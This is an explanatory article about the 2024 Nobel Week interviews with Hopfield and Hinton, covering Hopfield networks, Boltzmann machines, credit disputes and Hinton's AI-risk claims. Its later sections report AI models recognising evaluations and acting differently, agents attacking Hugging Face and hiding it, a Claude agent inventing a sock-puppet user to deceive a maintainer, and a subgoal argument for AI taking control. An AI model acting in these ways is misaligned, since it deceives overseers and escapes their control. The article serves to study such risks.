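# The Nobel Week 2024 interviews with John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton

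## What was recorded, and when

John J. Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced the award on 8 October 2024, citing their "foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". Nobel Prize Outreach, which runs nobelprize.org and the prize's video channels, later published an official filmed interview with each of them.

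Hopfield, born in Chicago in 1933, earned his doctorate at Cornell University in 1958 and was at Princeton University when he won the prize. At 91, he joined the press conference on Princeton's campus by video from a cottage in England, as Princeton University reported in *Princeton's John Hopfield receives Nobel Prize in physics* (2024). In 1982 he devised the Hopfield network, which stores patterns and recovers them from damaged versions. Hinton, born in London in 1947, earned his doctorate at the University of Edinburgh in 1978 and is a professor emeritus of computer science at the University of Toronto. He and Terrence Sejnowski, a student of Hopfield's, turned Hopfield's idea into the Boltzmann machine, a network that learns the statistical structure of its data. Hinton is not a physicist by his own account, and on the night of the announcement he described himself as someone who "doesn't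 really know what field he's in" but wants to understand how the brain works.

By the time he was interviewed in Stockholm, Hinton was also well known for warning about the dangers of AI. He had resigned in 2023 from Google, which builds AI systems, so that he could speak freely about those dangers, as Skuse recounted in *Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), an article for the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings.

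A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explained in its press release on the award, *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024), that the brain inspired this design, with units representing neurons and connections representing synapses. Each unit holds a value and influences the units it connects to. The network's overall behavior depends on the strengths of the connections.

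The weights are the numbers that set those strengths. For example, a unit might have two inputs with weights of 2 and −1. If both inputs are 1, the unit receives 2 − 1 = 1. If the second weight is −3 instead, the unit receives 2 − 3 = −1, so it may stay off where before it switched on. Changing the weight doesn't change the program's text.

To train a neural network, a computer runs it on examples and repeatedly makes small adjustments to its weights until it does its task well. The Academy illustrates this with a simple rule that strengthens the connection between two units when both have high values at the same time. The people who build a network write the rule for adjusting the weights but don't set the final weights themselves. Developers train large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, on vast amounts of text, mostly by having them predict the next fragment of a passage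 from the words before it.

### Two separate interviews

Nobel Prize Outreach filmed its official interview with Hinton in Stockholm on 6 December 2024, his 77th birthday, and put the text online as *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*. The video runs for 18 minutes and 52 seconds. It was posted on YouTube on 14 March 2025, according to a third-party copy of the entry for Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2025). Any predictions Hinton makes in the interview therefore date from fourteen weeks before the video was posted.

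The transcript is usable but has errors. Sejnowski's name appears as "Sinofsky", and a remark about "big chaps" that may not understand what they are saying is almost certainly about chatbots.

Hopfield's official interview is a separate, shorter film. A listing gives its length as 12 minutes and its date as 23 March 2025, nine days after Hinton's reached YouTube. That is probably the publication date, since Hinton's interview was published long after it was filmed. The filming date is unconfirmed, but the obvious guess is Nobel Week, the series of lectures, press conferences and ceremonies around 10 December 2024, because Hopfield was in Stockholm for it.

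There is no known joint official interview. Hinton gave his alone, and Hopfield's name appears only once in the transcript, where Hinton mentions that Sejnowski was Hopfield's student.

The two films are easy to confuse with other recordings that also feature only one of the laureates. Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton*, the web page that collects his interviews, also includes a telephone call with Adam Smith from the night of the announcement and a conversation with Victoria Dyring of the Swedish broadcaster SVT from the banquet on 10 December. *John Hopfield*, a Nobel Prize Conversations podcast episode released on 9 July 2025, is a conversation with Smith recorded at Hopfield's cottage in Selborne, England.

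### The occasions that brought both men together

The idea of a joint conversation may come from the days when Hopfield and Hinton appeared side by side in Stockholm. According to *Nobel Week Stockholm 2024* (2024), Nobel Prize Outreach's guide for journalists, the week began on 6 December with a visit to the Nobel Prize Museum, where the year's laureates were to meet one another for the first time and each donate an object. Hinton gave a 1987 microchip, made by Joshua Alspector, that holds a six-unit Boltzmann machine. Hopfield gave an electronic circuit that he had built in the early 2000s for a laboratory course at Princeton. *It helped me to write on*, also from Nobel Prize Outreach, records that students on the course assembled small networks by hand because Hopfield thought that building one was the way to understand it.

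A press conference followed at 9:30 on 7 December at the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. Nobel Prize Outreach's *Programme for Nobel Week 2024* (2024) announced it for the laureates in physics, chemistry and economic sciences, which would include both men. Hinton attended, but Hopfield's attendance is less certain. CKPG Today's news report *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* places Hinton there with laureates in chemistry and economics but does not say that Hopfield was present.

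Hopfield and Hinton gave their physics lectures on the morning of 8 December in the Aula Magna, a hall at Stockholm University. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' programme, *The Nobel Lectures 2024* (2024), lists Hopfield's *Physics is a point of view* (2024) first and Hinton's "Boltzmann Machines" second, in a shared 75-minute slot. The University of Toronto's article *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton delivers Nobel lecture alongside co-laureate* (2024) reports that Hopfield joined Hinton on stage after Hinton's lecture, and that they shook hands and posed for photographs. The article mistakenly places the lecture at the Swedish Academy, which hosted the literature lecture the day before. Footage of the physics lectures is the nearest thing to a joint recording of the two men, but it consists of two prepared talks, one after the other.

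The seating plan for the award ceremony on 10 December placed Hopfield in the first of the laureates' seats and Hinton in the second. Physics was scheduled for seven minutes from 16:14, including a presentation speech by Ellen Moons, chair of the Nobel Committee for Physics. Only one laureate for each prize speaks at the banquet afterwards, and Hinton spoke for physics.

Swedish Television and BBC World News recorded *Nobel Minds*, a televised round-table discussion, on 9 December in the Bernadotte Library of the Royal Palace, before an invited audience. Zeinab Badawi of the BBC hosted. Hopfield was not on the panel, though it would have been the natural place for him and Hinton to talk to each other. The panelists were Hinton, David Baker and Demis Hassabis from chemistry, Gary Ruvkun from medicine, and the economists Daron Acemoglu and James A. Robinson. The guide had listed these six in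 advance, and the University of Toronto confirmed them in *In photos* (2024), its day-by-day account of Hinton's trip.

### What Hinton's interview contains

Nobel Prize Outreach divides the film into ten questions and gives a time mark for each. The lengths below are measured from one mark to the next, so they include the question itself and, in the last row, any closing titles.

| Starts at | Lasts | Subject | Hinton's answer in brief |
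|---|---|---|---|
| 0:11 | 2:12 | Hearing about the prize | A night-time call in California, a suspected prank, a possible dream |
| 2:23 | 0:12 | Growing up in a family of famous researchers | Heavy pressure to succeed as an academic |
| 2:35 | 0:38 | What drew him to AI | A school friend's talk about memory and holograms |
| 3:13 | 5:51 | The greatest risks of AI | Misuse by people, then loss of control over AI itself |
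| 9:04 | 0:33 | Time left before AI outsmarts people | A guess, given as a range of years |
| 9:37 | 4:00 | Qualities a scientist needs | Confidence when nearly everyone else disagrees |
| 13:37 | 0:44 | Advice to young researchers | Keep an unusual idea until you find out why it is wrong |
| 14:21 | 0:28 | Scientists' responsibilities | They understand AI better than politicians do, yet disagree about it |
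| 14:49 | 0:49 | What he would have done differently | Worried about the long-term danger sooner |
| 15:38 | 3:14 | Plans for the prize money | Safe drinking water, and a prize for young researchers |

Hinton's answer about the risks of AI takes up 351 of the film's 1,132 seconds, or 31 per cent. With his answers about timing and regret, which concern the same danger, the share is 38 per cent. Most of the other questions would suit any laureate in any field, so the film's emphasis on AI risk comes largely from how long Hinton talked once somebody raised it, and presumably from how the editors cut the film.

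The transcript doesn't include the interviewer's name or any follow-up questions. Hinton moves from one large claim to the next, and nobody asks him where a figure comes from or presents a rival view. The interview is therefore a good record of what he believed in December 2024, but weaker evidence that he was right.

Hinton's longest answer on a subject other than science or risk was about the prize money. An equal share came to 5.5 million kronor. Hinton gave half of his to a Canadian organisation that trains people in indigenous communities to produce safe drinking water. He explained that he had once spent two months in Peru, where he adopted a child, and had learned there how much unsafe tap water affects daily life. He had wanted to give the other half to Sejnowski, because the two had agreed in the 1980s that if only one of them won a Nobel Prize for their work on Boltzmann machines,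 they would split it. (They had the prize in medicine in mind, because they thought they had found out how the brain works.) Sejnowski declined the money, saying that the award also covered later work in which he had played less part. They settled on a prize in Sejnowski's name for young researchers with "crazy theories of how the brain works". Hinton added that Sejnowski could easily have been the third laureate.

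### The dream calculation

In his first answer, Hinton said that the call from Stockholm reached him in a hotel room and that he suspected a prank because he does not do physics. Several Swedish accents on the line more or less persuaded him that the call was real. For a couple of days afterwards, though, he wondered whether he was dreaming, and he jokingly worked out the odds. He put the chance of a psychologist who was trying to understand the brain winning the physics prize at one in two million, which he called generous, and the chance of winning it in his own dream at one in two. He concluded that a dream was a million times more likely than reality.

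The division is correct:

(1/2) ÷ (1/2,000,000) = 1,000,000

But this number compares how well two explanations predict the phone call. It is a million times easier to get the prize in a dream of this kind than in waking life. How likely it is that Hinton was dreaming, given that the call came, is a different question, and to answer it he also needs the probability that he was dreaming before he takes the prize into account. Statisticians call this the prior probability. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, connects the two:

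odds of dreaming after the call = odds of dreaming before the call × 1,000,000

Whether the ratio supports Hinton's conclusion depends on how likely he was to be dreaming before the call. If dreaming and waking start out equally likely, the odds after the call are a million to one in favour of a dream, and his conclusion holds. If the starting chance of a dream is one in a million, the odds after the call are almost exactly even. If it is one in a billion, they are about a thousand to one that he is awake.

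Choosing the prior is not simple either. If a person dreams for two hours in every twenty-four, a moment picked at random has a one in twelve chance of falling in a dream. Multiplying those odds of 1 to 11 by a million still leaves the dream ahead by roughly 91,000 to 1. But Hinton was not at a random moment. He was holding a telephone and had heard a series of consistent voices, and the calculation should include that evidence too.

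The ratio also depends heavily on the figure of one in two, which amounts to assuming that half of his dreams are about winning the Nobel Prize in Physics. If only one dream in ten thousand is about that, the ratio falls from a million to 200.

Hinton then waited to see whether he would wake up, which was a sounder test than the arithmetic. Dreams rarely last for days, so each ordinary day that passed was strong evidence that he was not dreaming. By the time of the interview he had waited 59 days, and he reported that he had not woken up yet.

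## The history of neural networks that the laureates tell

Hinton traces his interest in the brain to a conversation at school. He told Nobel Prize Outreach that in about 1965 a friend who was "always much cleverer than me" came in talking about holograms and the possibility that the brain spreads its memories around in the same way. Each part of a hologram holds information about the whole scene, so each half of a cut hologram still shows all of it, only less sharply.

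The friend got the idea from Karl Lashley, an American psychologist who trained rats to run mazes and then removed parts of their brains. How much the rats forgot depended mainly on how much tissue Lashley removed, and much less on where it came from. He concluded that a memory is spread over many neurons rather than located in one place, but he could not explain how neurons would store or retrieve such a memory.

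Hopfield's 1982 network is a possible mechanism, though he came to it from biochemistry. In the slides for his Nobel lecture, he gave much of the credit to his 1974 paper on kinetic proofreading, which cells use to correct errors in their chemistry. That paper led him to think about what a whole network of reactions does, rather than about the structure of the molecules.

### How a Hopfield network remembers

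Each unit is in one of two states, +1 or −1. (Hopfield's original paper used 1 and 0, but the arithmetic is tidier with +1 and −1.) Every unit connects to every other unit, and each connection has the same weight in both directions. To store a single pattern x, which is a list of +1s and −1s, set the weight between units i and j to

w_ij = x_i x_j

The weight is +1 if the two units match in the pattern and −1 if they differ. This is a version of the rule for strengthening connections that the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949.

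The network as a whole has an energy, where s_i is the current state of unit i:

E = −½ Σ w_ij s_i s_j, summed over all i ≠ j

The sum counts each pair twice, and the half corrects for that. A pair of units lowers the energy by 1 if the two have the same relation as in the stored pattern, and raises it by 1 if they don't. Physicists already used this formula for magnetic materials, where s_i stood for the direction of an atom's magnetism. Hopfield knew this well, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024).

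The network updates one randomly chosen unit at a time. Unit i adds up its input from the others, h_i = Σ w_ij s_j, then becomes +1 if the input is positive, becomes −1 if it is negative, and stays the same if it is zero. If the weights are symmetric, these updates never raise the energy, because unit i's part of the energy is −s_i h_i, and giving s_i the same sign as h_i makes that part as low as it can be. An update that flips a unit lowers the energy by 2|h_i|. Since a network of N units has only 2^N possible configurations, the energy can't keep falling forever, and the network eventually stops changing.

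Take four units and the pattern x = (+1, +1, −1, −1). The weights w_12 and w_34 are +1, and the other four are −1. When the network is in the stored pattern, all six pairs are as they should be, so E = −6. Now flip the first unit, which gives (−1, +1, −1, −1). The three pairs that include unit 1 are wrong and the other three are still right, so E = 3 − 3 = 0. Updating unit 1 gives

h_1 = (+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) = 3

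The input is positive, so the unit goes back to +1. This one update restores the memory and lowers the energy by 2 × 3, to −6. Updating another unit first would not have changed the result, because units 2, 3 and 4 have inputs of +1, −1 and −1, which agree with their current states.

With two errors the network is less reliable. From (−1, −1, −1, −1), where the energy is +2, it recovers the pattern if unit 1 or unit 2 updates first. If unit 3 or unit 4 updates first, it ends up at (−1, −1, +1, +1), the negative of the pattern. Nobody stored that state, but its energy is also −6, because reversing every unit leaves all the products unchanged. In his Nobel lecture, *Boltzmann Machines*, Hinton (2024) showed another small network with two states in which it can settle, and explained that the final state of such a network depends on where it starts and can depend on the order of the updates.

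A network can store several patterns by adding together the weights worked out for each one, as *Memory formation in matter* (2018) describes. Every weight then carries a trace of every memory, much as Lashley supposed. *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) gives a limit of about 0.14 patterns per unit for a network that uses Hebb's rule and stores unrelated patterns, so a thousand units hold about 140. Beyond that, the patterns interfere with one another and retrieval breaks down. Hopfield worked on later versions that store far more.

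### What the Boltzmann machine adds

A Hopfield network can store only the patterns it is given. Hinton and Sejnowski wanted a network that could infer what had produced its input. Hinton's example in the lecture was a line drawing of a cube, which people can see in two ways. Each line in the drawing could come from many edges in three-dimensional space, and the network has to find a set of edges that fit together.

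So they divided the units into visible ones, which hold the data, and hidden ones, which hold an interpretation of it. In the cube example, each hidden unit stands for a possible edge. Units for edges that could have produced the same line inhibit each other through negative weights, and units for edges that meet at right angles support each other. If the weights are right, the low-energy configurations are the sensible ways to see the drawing.

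They also made the units random. A Hopfield network can only go downhill, so it gets stuck in the first valley it reaches, even if a much deeper one lies nearby. In a Boltzmann machine, a unit usually does what its input favors but sometimes does the opposite:

P(s_i = +1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2h_i/T))

T is a "temperature" that sets how random the units are. (With units of 1 and 0, the 2 disappears.) After enough updates, the probability of finding the whole network in a configuration s depends only on its energy:

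P(s) ∝ e^(−E(s)/T)

This is the Boltzmann distribution, which physicists use for gases and magnets, and it gives the machine its name. The network never stops changing, but the share of time it spends in each configuration settles. In the four-unit example with T = 2, the flipped unit has a 95 per cent chance of returning to +1. In the long run the network spends about 80 per cent of its time in the stored pattern or its negative, 16 per cent with one unit out of place, and 4 per cent halfway between the two. As T approaches zero, the randomness disappears and the units follow Hopfield's rule.

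Nobody could set the weights of a large network like this by hand. The learning rule that Hinton and Sejnowski found in 1983 is

change in w_ij = ε (⟨s_i s_j⟩_data − ⟨s_i s_j⟩_model)

where ε is a small number and the angle brackets are averages. For the first average, hold the visible units fixed on real examples, let the hidden units settle into equilibrium, and record how often units i and j agree. For the second, let every unit run freely and record the same thing. If two units agree 80 per cent of the time with real data, their average product is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If they agree only half the time when the network runs freely, the average is 0, and the weight between them goes up by 0.6ε. Learning stops when the two averages match for every connection.

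The first half of the rule is close to Hopfield's way of storing patterns, averaged over many examples. In the second half, which is new, the network unlearns what it has "dreamed", so Hinton calls the two halves wake and sleep. On average the rule makes the training examples more probable, and updating each weight requires only information from the two units it connects.

But the rule was far too slow, because every small change to the weights required the network to reach equilibrium twice. Seventeen years later Hinton found that hidden units could reach equilibrium in one step if they weren't connected to each other, and that a rough shortcut could replace most of the sleep phase. These restricted Boltzmann machines were practical, and Netflix used them, with other methods, to predict which films its customers would like.

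### How much survives in today's models

Very little of the Boltzmann machine is still in use. Today's models, including large language models, learn mainly by backpropagation. The computer runs the network forward on an example and measures the error in its output. It then works back through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Unlike the Boltzmann machine, this method doesn't need random units, symmetric weights or a sleep phase. Hinton also helped make it famous, in a 1986 paper with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams.

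The philosopher Peter Ludlow criticised the prize in 3:16 AM's *About that Nobel Prize in Physics…*, writing that Boltzmann machines "don't really play any role" in large language models and accusing the Nobel organisation of hype for suggesting otherwise. The Salk Institute (2026), where Sejnowski works, takes nearly the opposite view. It credits his early work, including the Boltzmann machine, with laying the groundwork for tools like ChatGPT.

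Ludlow is right about how the models work, and Hinton doesn't dispute it, but Hinton's own claim is about history. Before 2006, many researchers thought networks with many densely connected layers were impossible to train. Hinton's group trained such networks one layer at a time as restricted Boltzmann machines, then refined the result with backpropagation. In 2009 two of his students, George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, used this method to recognize fragments of speech better than existing methods did, and by 2012 it was in Google's Android phones. Researchers then found simpler ways to choose the starting weights and dropped the Boltzmann machines. Hinton fairly described them, more modestly than Salk did, as "historical enzymes" because they had made a transition possible and were not needed after it.

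Some of the mathematics is still in use. To choose the next fragment of text, a language model scores each candidate and turns the scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula, and developers still call the adjustable number in it the temperature. Attention, the operation by which a language model picks out the relevant parts of a text, is equivalent to one update of a modern Hopfield network, but researchers noticed this only after attention was in wide use, so attention was not derived from Hopfield networks. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025) reviews how Hopfield's original network has been used to explain how cells take on different types and how molecules assemble themselves.

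### The pact with Sejnowski

Hinton says that he and Sejnowski contributed equally to the Boltzmann machine, and that neither would have had the theory without talking to the other. They agreed in 1983 to split any Nobel Prize for it, according to NeurIPS's *Announcing the 2025 Sejnowski-Hinton Prize* (2025). Sejnowski turned down his half share, 2.75 million kronor (roughly US$250,000 at the time), and it went to NeurIPS, the main annual conference on neural networks. The Sejnowski-Hinton Prize pays out $10,000 a year, so the money should last about 25 years even without interest.

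Deschamps (2024) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton to donate some of Nobel winnings to create new annual award* that the prize would go to teams of two or more researchers under 40 with a novel theory of how the brain works. When it was first awarded, in November 2025, it was for a paper from the past ten years that had already influenced the field, and NeurIPS no longer mentioned an age limit. Rewarding such papers is safer than rewarding the "crazy theories" that Hinton had in mind.

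Timothy Lillicrap, Daniel Cownden, Douglas Tweed and Colin Akerman won for a 2016 paper on a problem that bothered Hinton and Sejnowski in the 1980s. Backpropagation is an implausible theory of the brain, partly because the error signals must travel back through an exact copy of the forward weights, and nobody knows how real neurons could keep such a copy. The four researchers sent the errors back through fixed random weights instead. The network still learned, because its forward weights gradually aligned with the random ones. Hinton and Sejnowski sat on the seven-person committee that chose the paper.

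No 2026 winner appears to have been announced by early December, but the conference had not ended by then. NeurIPS (2026) had scheduled its workshops for 11 to 13 December.

### Who else deserved credit

Up to three people can share a Nobel Prize in Physics, but only Hopfield and Hinton shared the 2024 prize. Besides Sejnowski, a strong candidate for the third place was Shun'ichi Amari, a Japanese engineer and neuroscientist who in 1972 published a network that stores patterns as stable states, ten years before Hopfield did. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his own work on neural networks, has argued especially forcefully for Amari.

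The priority isn't seriously in doubt. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes Hopfield as "unknowingly building on" Amari's work. *Restricted Boltzmann Machine and Deep Belief Network* (2021) credits William Little with proposing in 1974 that a neural network could have the structure of the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism, and says Hopfield extended the idea to memory.

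The Nobel committee knew about these papers. Its scientific background has one sentence, with six numbered references, on earlier researchers who took inspiration from magnetic systems to build networks with feedback. Amari, Little and Kaoru Nakano, another Japanese pioneer, are named only in the reference list, while Hebb, Frank Rosenblatt, Kunihiko Fukushima and Schmidhuber are named in the text. The committee was more open about backpropagation, writing that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams "reinvented" a scheme that others had already applied to related problems, but it again named those others only in the references.

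Besides describing the network, Hopfield showed that its energy only falls, and he presented memory as a collective effect of the kind physicists study. Physicists then used the mathematics of spin glasses, which are disordered magnets, to calculate how much such a network can store. This is a good reason to give Hopfield a prize for physics, but it doesn't justify leaving Amari, who received the Kyoto Prize in 2025, out of a twelve-page history of the subject.

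### The comparison with continental drift

When the interviewer asked what qualities a scientist needs, Hinton talked mostly about being in a minority. His atheist parents sent him to a Christian school, where he was sure that everyone else was wrong. When he was about nine, he and his father heard a radio programme about continental drift, which nearly all geologists then dismissed. He says the theory's treatment is the closest parallel he knows to what happened to neural networks. In both cases, as he tells it, there was plenty of evidence, but the experts wouldn't look at it.

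His outline of the geology is about right. Alfred Wegener, a meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had moved, and pointed to matching coastlines, rocks and fossils. Most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s, when surveys showed that the ocean floor was spreading. But they had a serious objection, because no known force could push a continent through solid rock, and the forces Wegener suggested were much too weak.

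Neural networks had a similar gap. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert drew attention to the limits of Rosenblatt's network, which could adjust only its last layer of weights. The network could not learn, for example, to switch on when exactly one of two inputs was on. Extra trainable layers would solve the problem, but there was no established way to train them. Critics of both theories were right that a mechanism was missing, and in both cases somebody later supplied it. In this respect Hinton's comparison is better than he makes it sound, because he presents the resistance as little more than prejudice.

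He also exaggerates the resistance to neural networks. He says AI researchers "basically refused to allow people to publish" work on them in their journals. That may be true of particular journals, but the first Boltzmann machine paper that the Nobel committee cites appeared in 1983 in the proceedings of AAAI, the main American conference on AI. The full version came out in *Cognitive Science* in 1985, and the backpropagation paper in *Nature* a year later. The committee describes a loss of funding after 1969 and then a "rapid expansion" in the 1980s. By the mid-1990s, American banks were using neural networks to read checks. Continental drift took longer to gain acceptance, as most geologists accepted it only three decades after Wegener's death in 1930.

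Hinton's main evidence was that the brain is a neural network and it learns. This proves that some network of neurons can learn difficult things, but not that artificial ones can, and Hinton himself doubts that the brain uses backpropagation, the method that eventually worked. Continental drift is also a different case, because the continents had moved whether or not anyone believed it. Neural networks became much more capable as computers got faster and data more plentiful, so a skeptic who said in 1990 that they couldn't hold a conversation was correct.

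Hinton allows for some of this when he warns young researchers that most of their unusual ideas will turn out to be wrong.

### Whether language models understand

Hinton won the argument about whether neural networks would work, but he still disagrees with other scientists about whether chatbots understand what they are saying. He complained in the interview that some of them say it is all "just a statistical trick". He said there is plenty of evidence that chatbots do understand, but didn't say what it was. The Nobel committee took a different view in its material on the broader question of whether computers can think. *Hopfield Networks, Boltzmann Machines and Feed-forward Networks* (Wollowski, 2024), a set of slides on the prize documents, quotes the statement that "computers cannot think" and can only mimic functions such as memory and learning.

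The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller stated the skeptical view most clearly in 2020, and Bender defended it again in *The AI Con* (2025), written with the sociologist Alex Hanna. On this view, meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, such as an object or a speaker's intention, so a system that has seen only text can't learn meaning, however much text it sees. Bender and Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. The other person is then attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't give any useful help, because it has never seen a stick or a bear.

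Hinton has answered this kind of argument in other interviews. He accepts that language models are trained to predict the next word, but says nobody can do that really well without understanding what came before. If a detective story ends with "the murderer was", the best way to predict the name is to follow the plot. On his account, the model turns words into large sets of learned features and predicts the next word from how those features interact. He thinks people understand language in much the same way.

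The octopus argument has failed as a prediction about behavior. Language models give useful answers about situations nobody has described before, which the octopus was supposed to be unable to do. Many models now also learn from images and the results of their own actions, so the premise that they have seen only text no longer fits them. Bender and Koller can still reply that useful answers are not the same as meaning, and no test of a model's answers could prove them wrong about that. But if a model can do the same things without understanding, its lack of understanding is no reason to worry less about what it might do.

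## Hinton's warnings about misuse and loss of control

Hinton warns of two kinds of danger from AI. People may misuse it while they are still in charge, and later AI itself may take over. He told Nobel Prize Outreach that misuse is very urgent, though slightly more of his answer was about AI taking over.

Hinton's list of misuses starts with jobs. He said AI raises productivity, but some people lose their work while others get rich, and he doesn't know what to do about that. He also said that fake videos are already corrupting elections and that criminals are using AI to improve their cyber-attacks. He expects it will soon be fairly easy to design a virus like the one that causes Covid, so "one crazy person can cause endless chaos". He thinks companies make these dangers worse when they release open weights, which anyone can download and retrain. Defenders of open weights reply that outside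 researchers need them, and that a few companies would otherwise control the technology. In his banquet speech four days later, he added mass surveillance by authoritarian governments and weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill, according to Longterm Wiki's *Geoffrey Hinton Nobel Prize Acceptance Speech (2024)*.

### The rise in phishing

Hinton said that phishing attacks, which trick people into handing over passwords or money, went up 1,200 per cent "last year" (2023), and that large language models were probably the main reason. He named no source. The closest match is a press release from SlashNext (2023), which sells protection against phishing. It reported that malicious messages increased by 1,265 per cent, or nearly fourteenfold, between the last quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2023. ChatGPT came out in the first of those quarters, and SlashNext's chief executive,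 Patrick Harr, said this was "not a coincidence". He also said that criminals were using such tools, but the release doesn't give the number of messages written with them.

The size of the rise is doubtful too. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on SlashNext’s 2023 report on phishing* (2023) points out that SlashNext did not disclose how many emails it had examined, so outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from the company checking more mail. Another security company, Zscaler, put the rise in 2023 at 58.2 per cent, according to The Stack's *The new face of an old threat*. The FBI received about 300,000 phishing complaints in 2022 and about the same number in 2023, though many victims never complain. AI is also not the only possible cause. When SlashNext reported another large rise in late 2024, its researchers attributed part of it to ready-made phishing kits, according to KnowBe4's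 *Credential Phishing Increased by 703% in H2 2024*.

Experiments are better evidence of what AI can do. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) reports an experiment in which 101 participants received ordinary scam emails and phishing emails written by human experts, by AI, and by AI with human help. The AI's emails did about as well as the experts', which makes AI about as persuasive as a skilled criminal. The bigger gain is probably in cost, which AI can cut by up to 95 per cent, according to research that The Stack cites. Cheaper phishing should mean more of it, so Hinton's explanation is plausible, but the 1,200 per cent figure doesn't show that it's correct.

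### Whether bias is easier to measure in AI

Hinton worries less about bias than many people do. He gave the example of a model that decides which prisoners get parole. If past parole boards released white prisoners and kept black ones in, a model that learns from their decisions will do the same. But you can freeze the model's weights and measure how much it discriminates. People behave differently when they realize someone is measuring them, which he called the "Volkswagen effect", after the cars that Volkswagen programmed to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them.

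A frozen model is a good experimental subject because an auditor can give it the same file twice, changing only the prisoner's race, and repeat this thousands of times. A parole board would soon notice such a test, but researchers can still measure discrimination in people who don't know they are being tested. In 2004, a study by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers nearly 5,000 invented résumés under randomly assigned names. Those with white-sounding names got about 50 per cent more calls. Such studies are laborious, and researchers learn more from them about employers in general than about any one employer.

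A bigger difficulty is that AI models, like Volkswagen's cars, can detect a test and behave differently during it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The best model scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Freezing the weights does not prevent this, because the ability to recognize a test is in the weights.

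Hinton's claim mostly holds for his own example. If a model only turns parole files into scores, auditors can test it on real files with one detail changed, which look just like the files it normally scores. The claim is much weaker for chatbots and agents, whose inputs contain many more clues about whether they are being tested.

### The argument for a takeover

In the interview, Hinton's reasoning about the longer term has five steps:

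1. AI will become more intelligent than people. Leading researchers disagree about when, but hardly about whether.
2. Less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones.
3. The only good exception he knows is a baby controlling its mother, and evolution "had to put a lot of work" into that.
4. Nobody programs a trained network line by line. It extracts its structure from data, so its makers can't assume that they have built in control.
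5. Nobody knows whether people can stay in control, so they should do a lot of basic research on the question now.

Hinton said that people who are sure AI will take over are crazy, and so are people who are sure that all will be fine.

Step 4 is a fact about how developers make these systems. Hinton goes on to say that AI will be "like us", but that doesn't follow, because a network can learn from human writing without acquiring human drives. Step 1 is a forecast supported by expert opinion and rapid recent progress. Steps 2 and 3 are analogies to creatures that evolved to look after themselves and their offspring, whereas developers choose what to train an AI to do. Some cases also fit step 2 badly. For example, generals and politicians directed the physicists who built the atomic bomb, though Hinton could fairly answer that the gap in intelligence there was small or nonexistent.

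Hinton said the same of the baby and its mother, which is odd, because a baby can do almost nothing that its mother can. The baby gets its way because its mother cares about it. So the example is more encouraging than he made it sound, and he later based a proposal on it.

The conclusion in step 5 requires much weaker assumptions than the steps before it, since someone who puts the chance of a takeover at one in a hundred could still want the research.

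The interview does not explain why an intelligent machine would want control. Hinton gave a reason in a September 2026 interview with *The Atlantic*, which Ma (2026) summarized in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. An AI with a goal works out subgoals, which are things it needs to do first. Staying in operation and having control are useful for almost any goal. A very capable AI might therefore, without any malice, take control from people "because that's the way to get stuff done".

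Some direct evidence now supports this step. In July 2026, OpenAI agents whose task was to exploit a software flaw attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They worked together and tried to hide what they had done. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that about 1,200 agents had reached the internet without permission. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) described a Claude agent that posted malicious code during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, then invented a second user to persuade the human maintainer that the code was reasonable. Deception helped these agents finish their tasks, as the argument about subgoals predicts. But people had set those tasks and discovered what the agents had done, and neither case shows an AI trying to keep power permanently.

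### Raising a child

Hinton thinks that if nobody can program good behavior into a network, its makers are like parents. They can reward and punish, but they influence it mainly by setting a good example. He complained that companies train chatbots on all the text they can get, including the diaries of serial killers, which no one would use to teach a child to read.

The comparison describes training fairly well. A language model first learns to imitate text, and developers then reward the answers they prefer. A 2025 experiment also supports the comparison. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the requests in the training examples explained that the flaws were for a security class. Both the bad examples and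 the apparent reason for them seem to shape a model's general character.

But a child is born with a capacity for attachment and sympathy, while a network starts with random weights. Rewards may also teach the network only to please whoever gives them, a point Hinton made himself in November 2026. Field quotes him as saying that producing answers people like is "not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended".

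### When AI might surpass people

Hinton guessed that there was "a good chance, a 50% chance" that AI would become smarter than people in five to 20 years. He then remembered that he had made the same guess a year earlier and changed the range to four to 19 years, which kept the estimated dates at roughly 2028 to 2043.

It isn't clear whether the 50 per cent is the chance that AI overtakes people within those years rather than sooner, or the chance that it does so at any time up to 2043. Hinton also said that it was "quite likely" to have happened in 20 years' time, which sounds like better than even odds. He didn't define "smarter than us".

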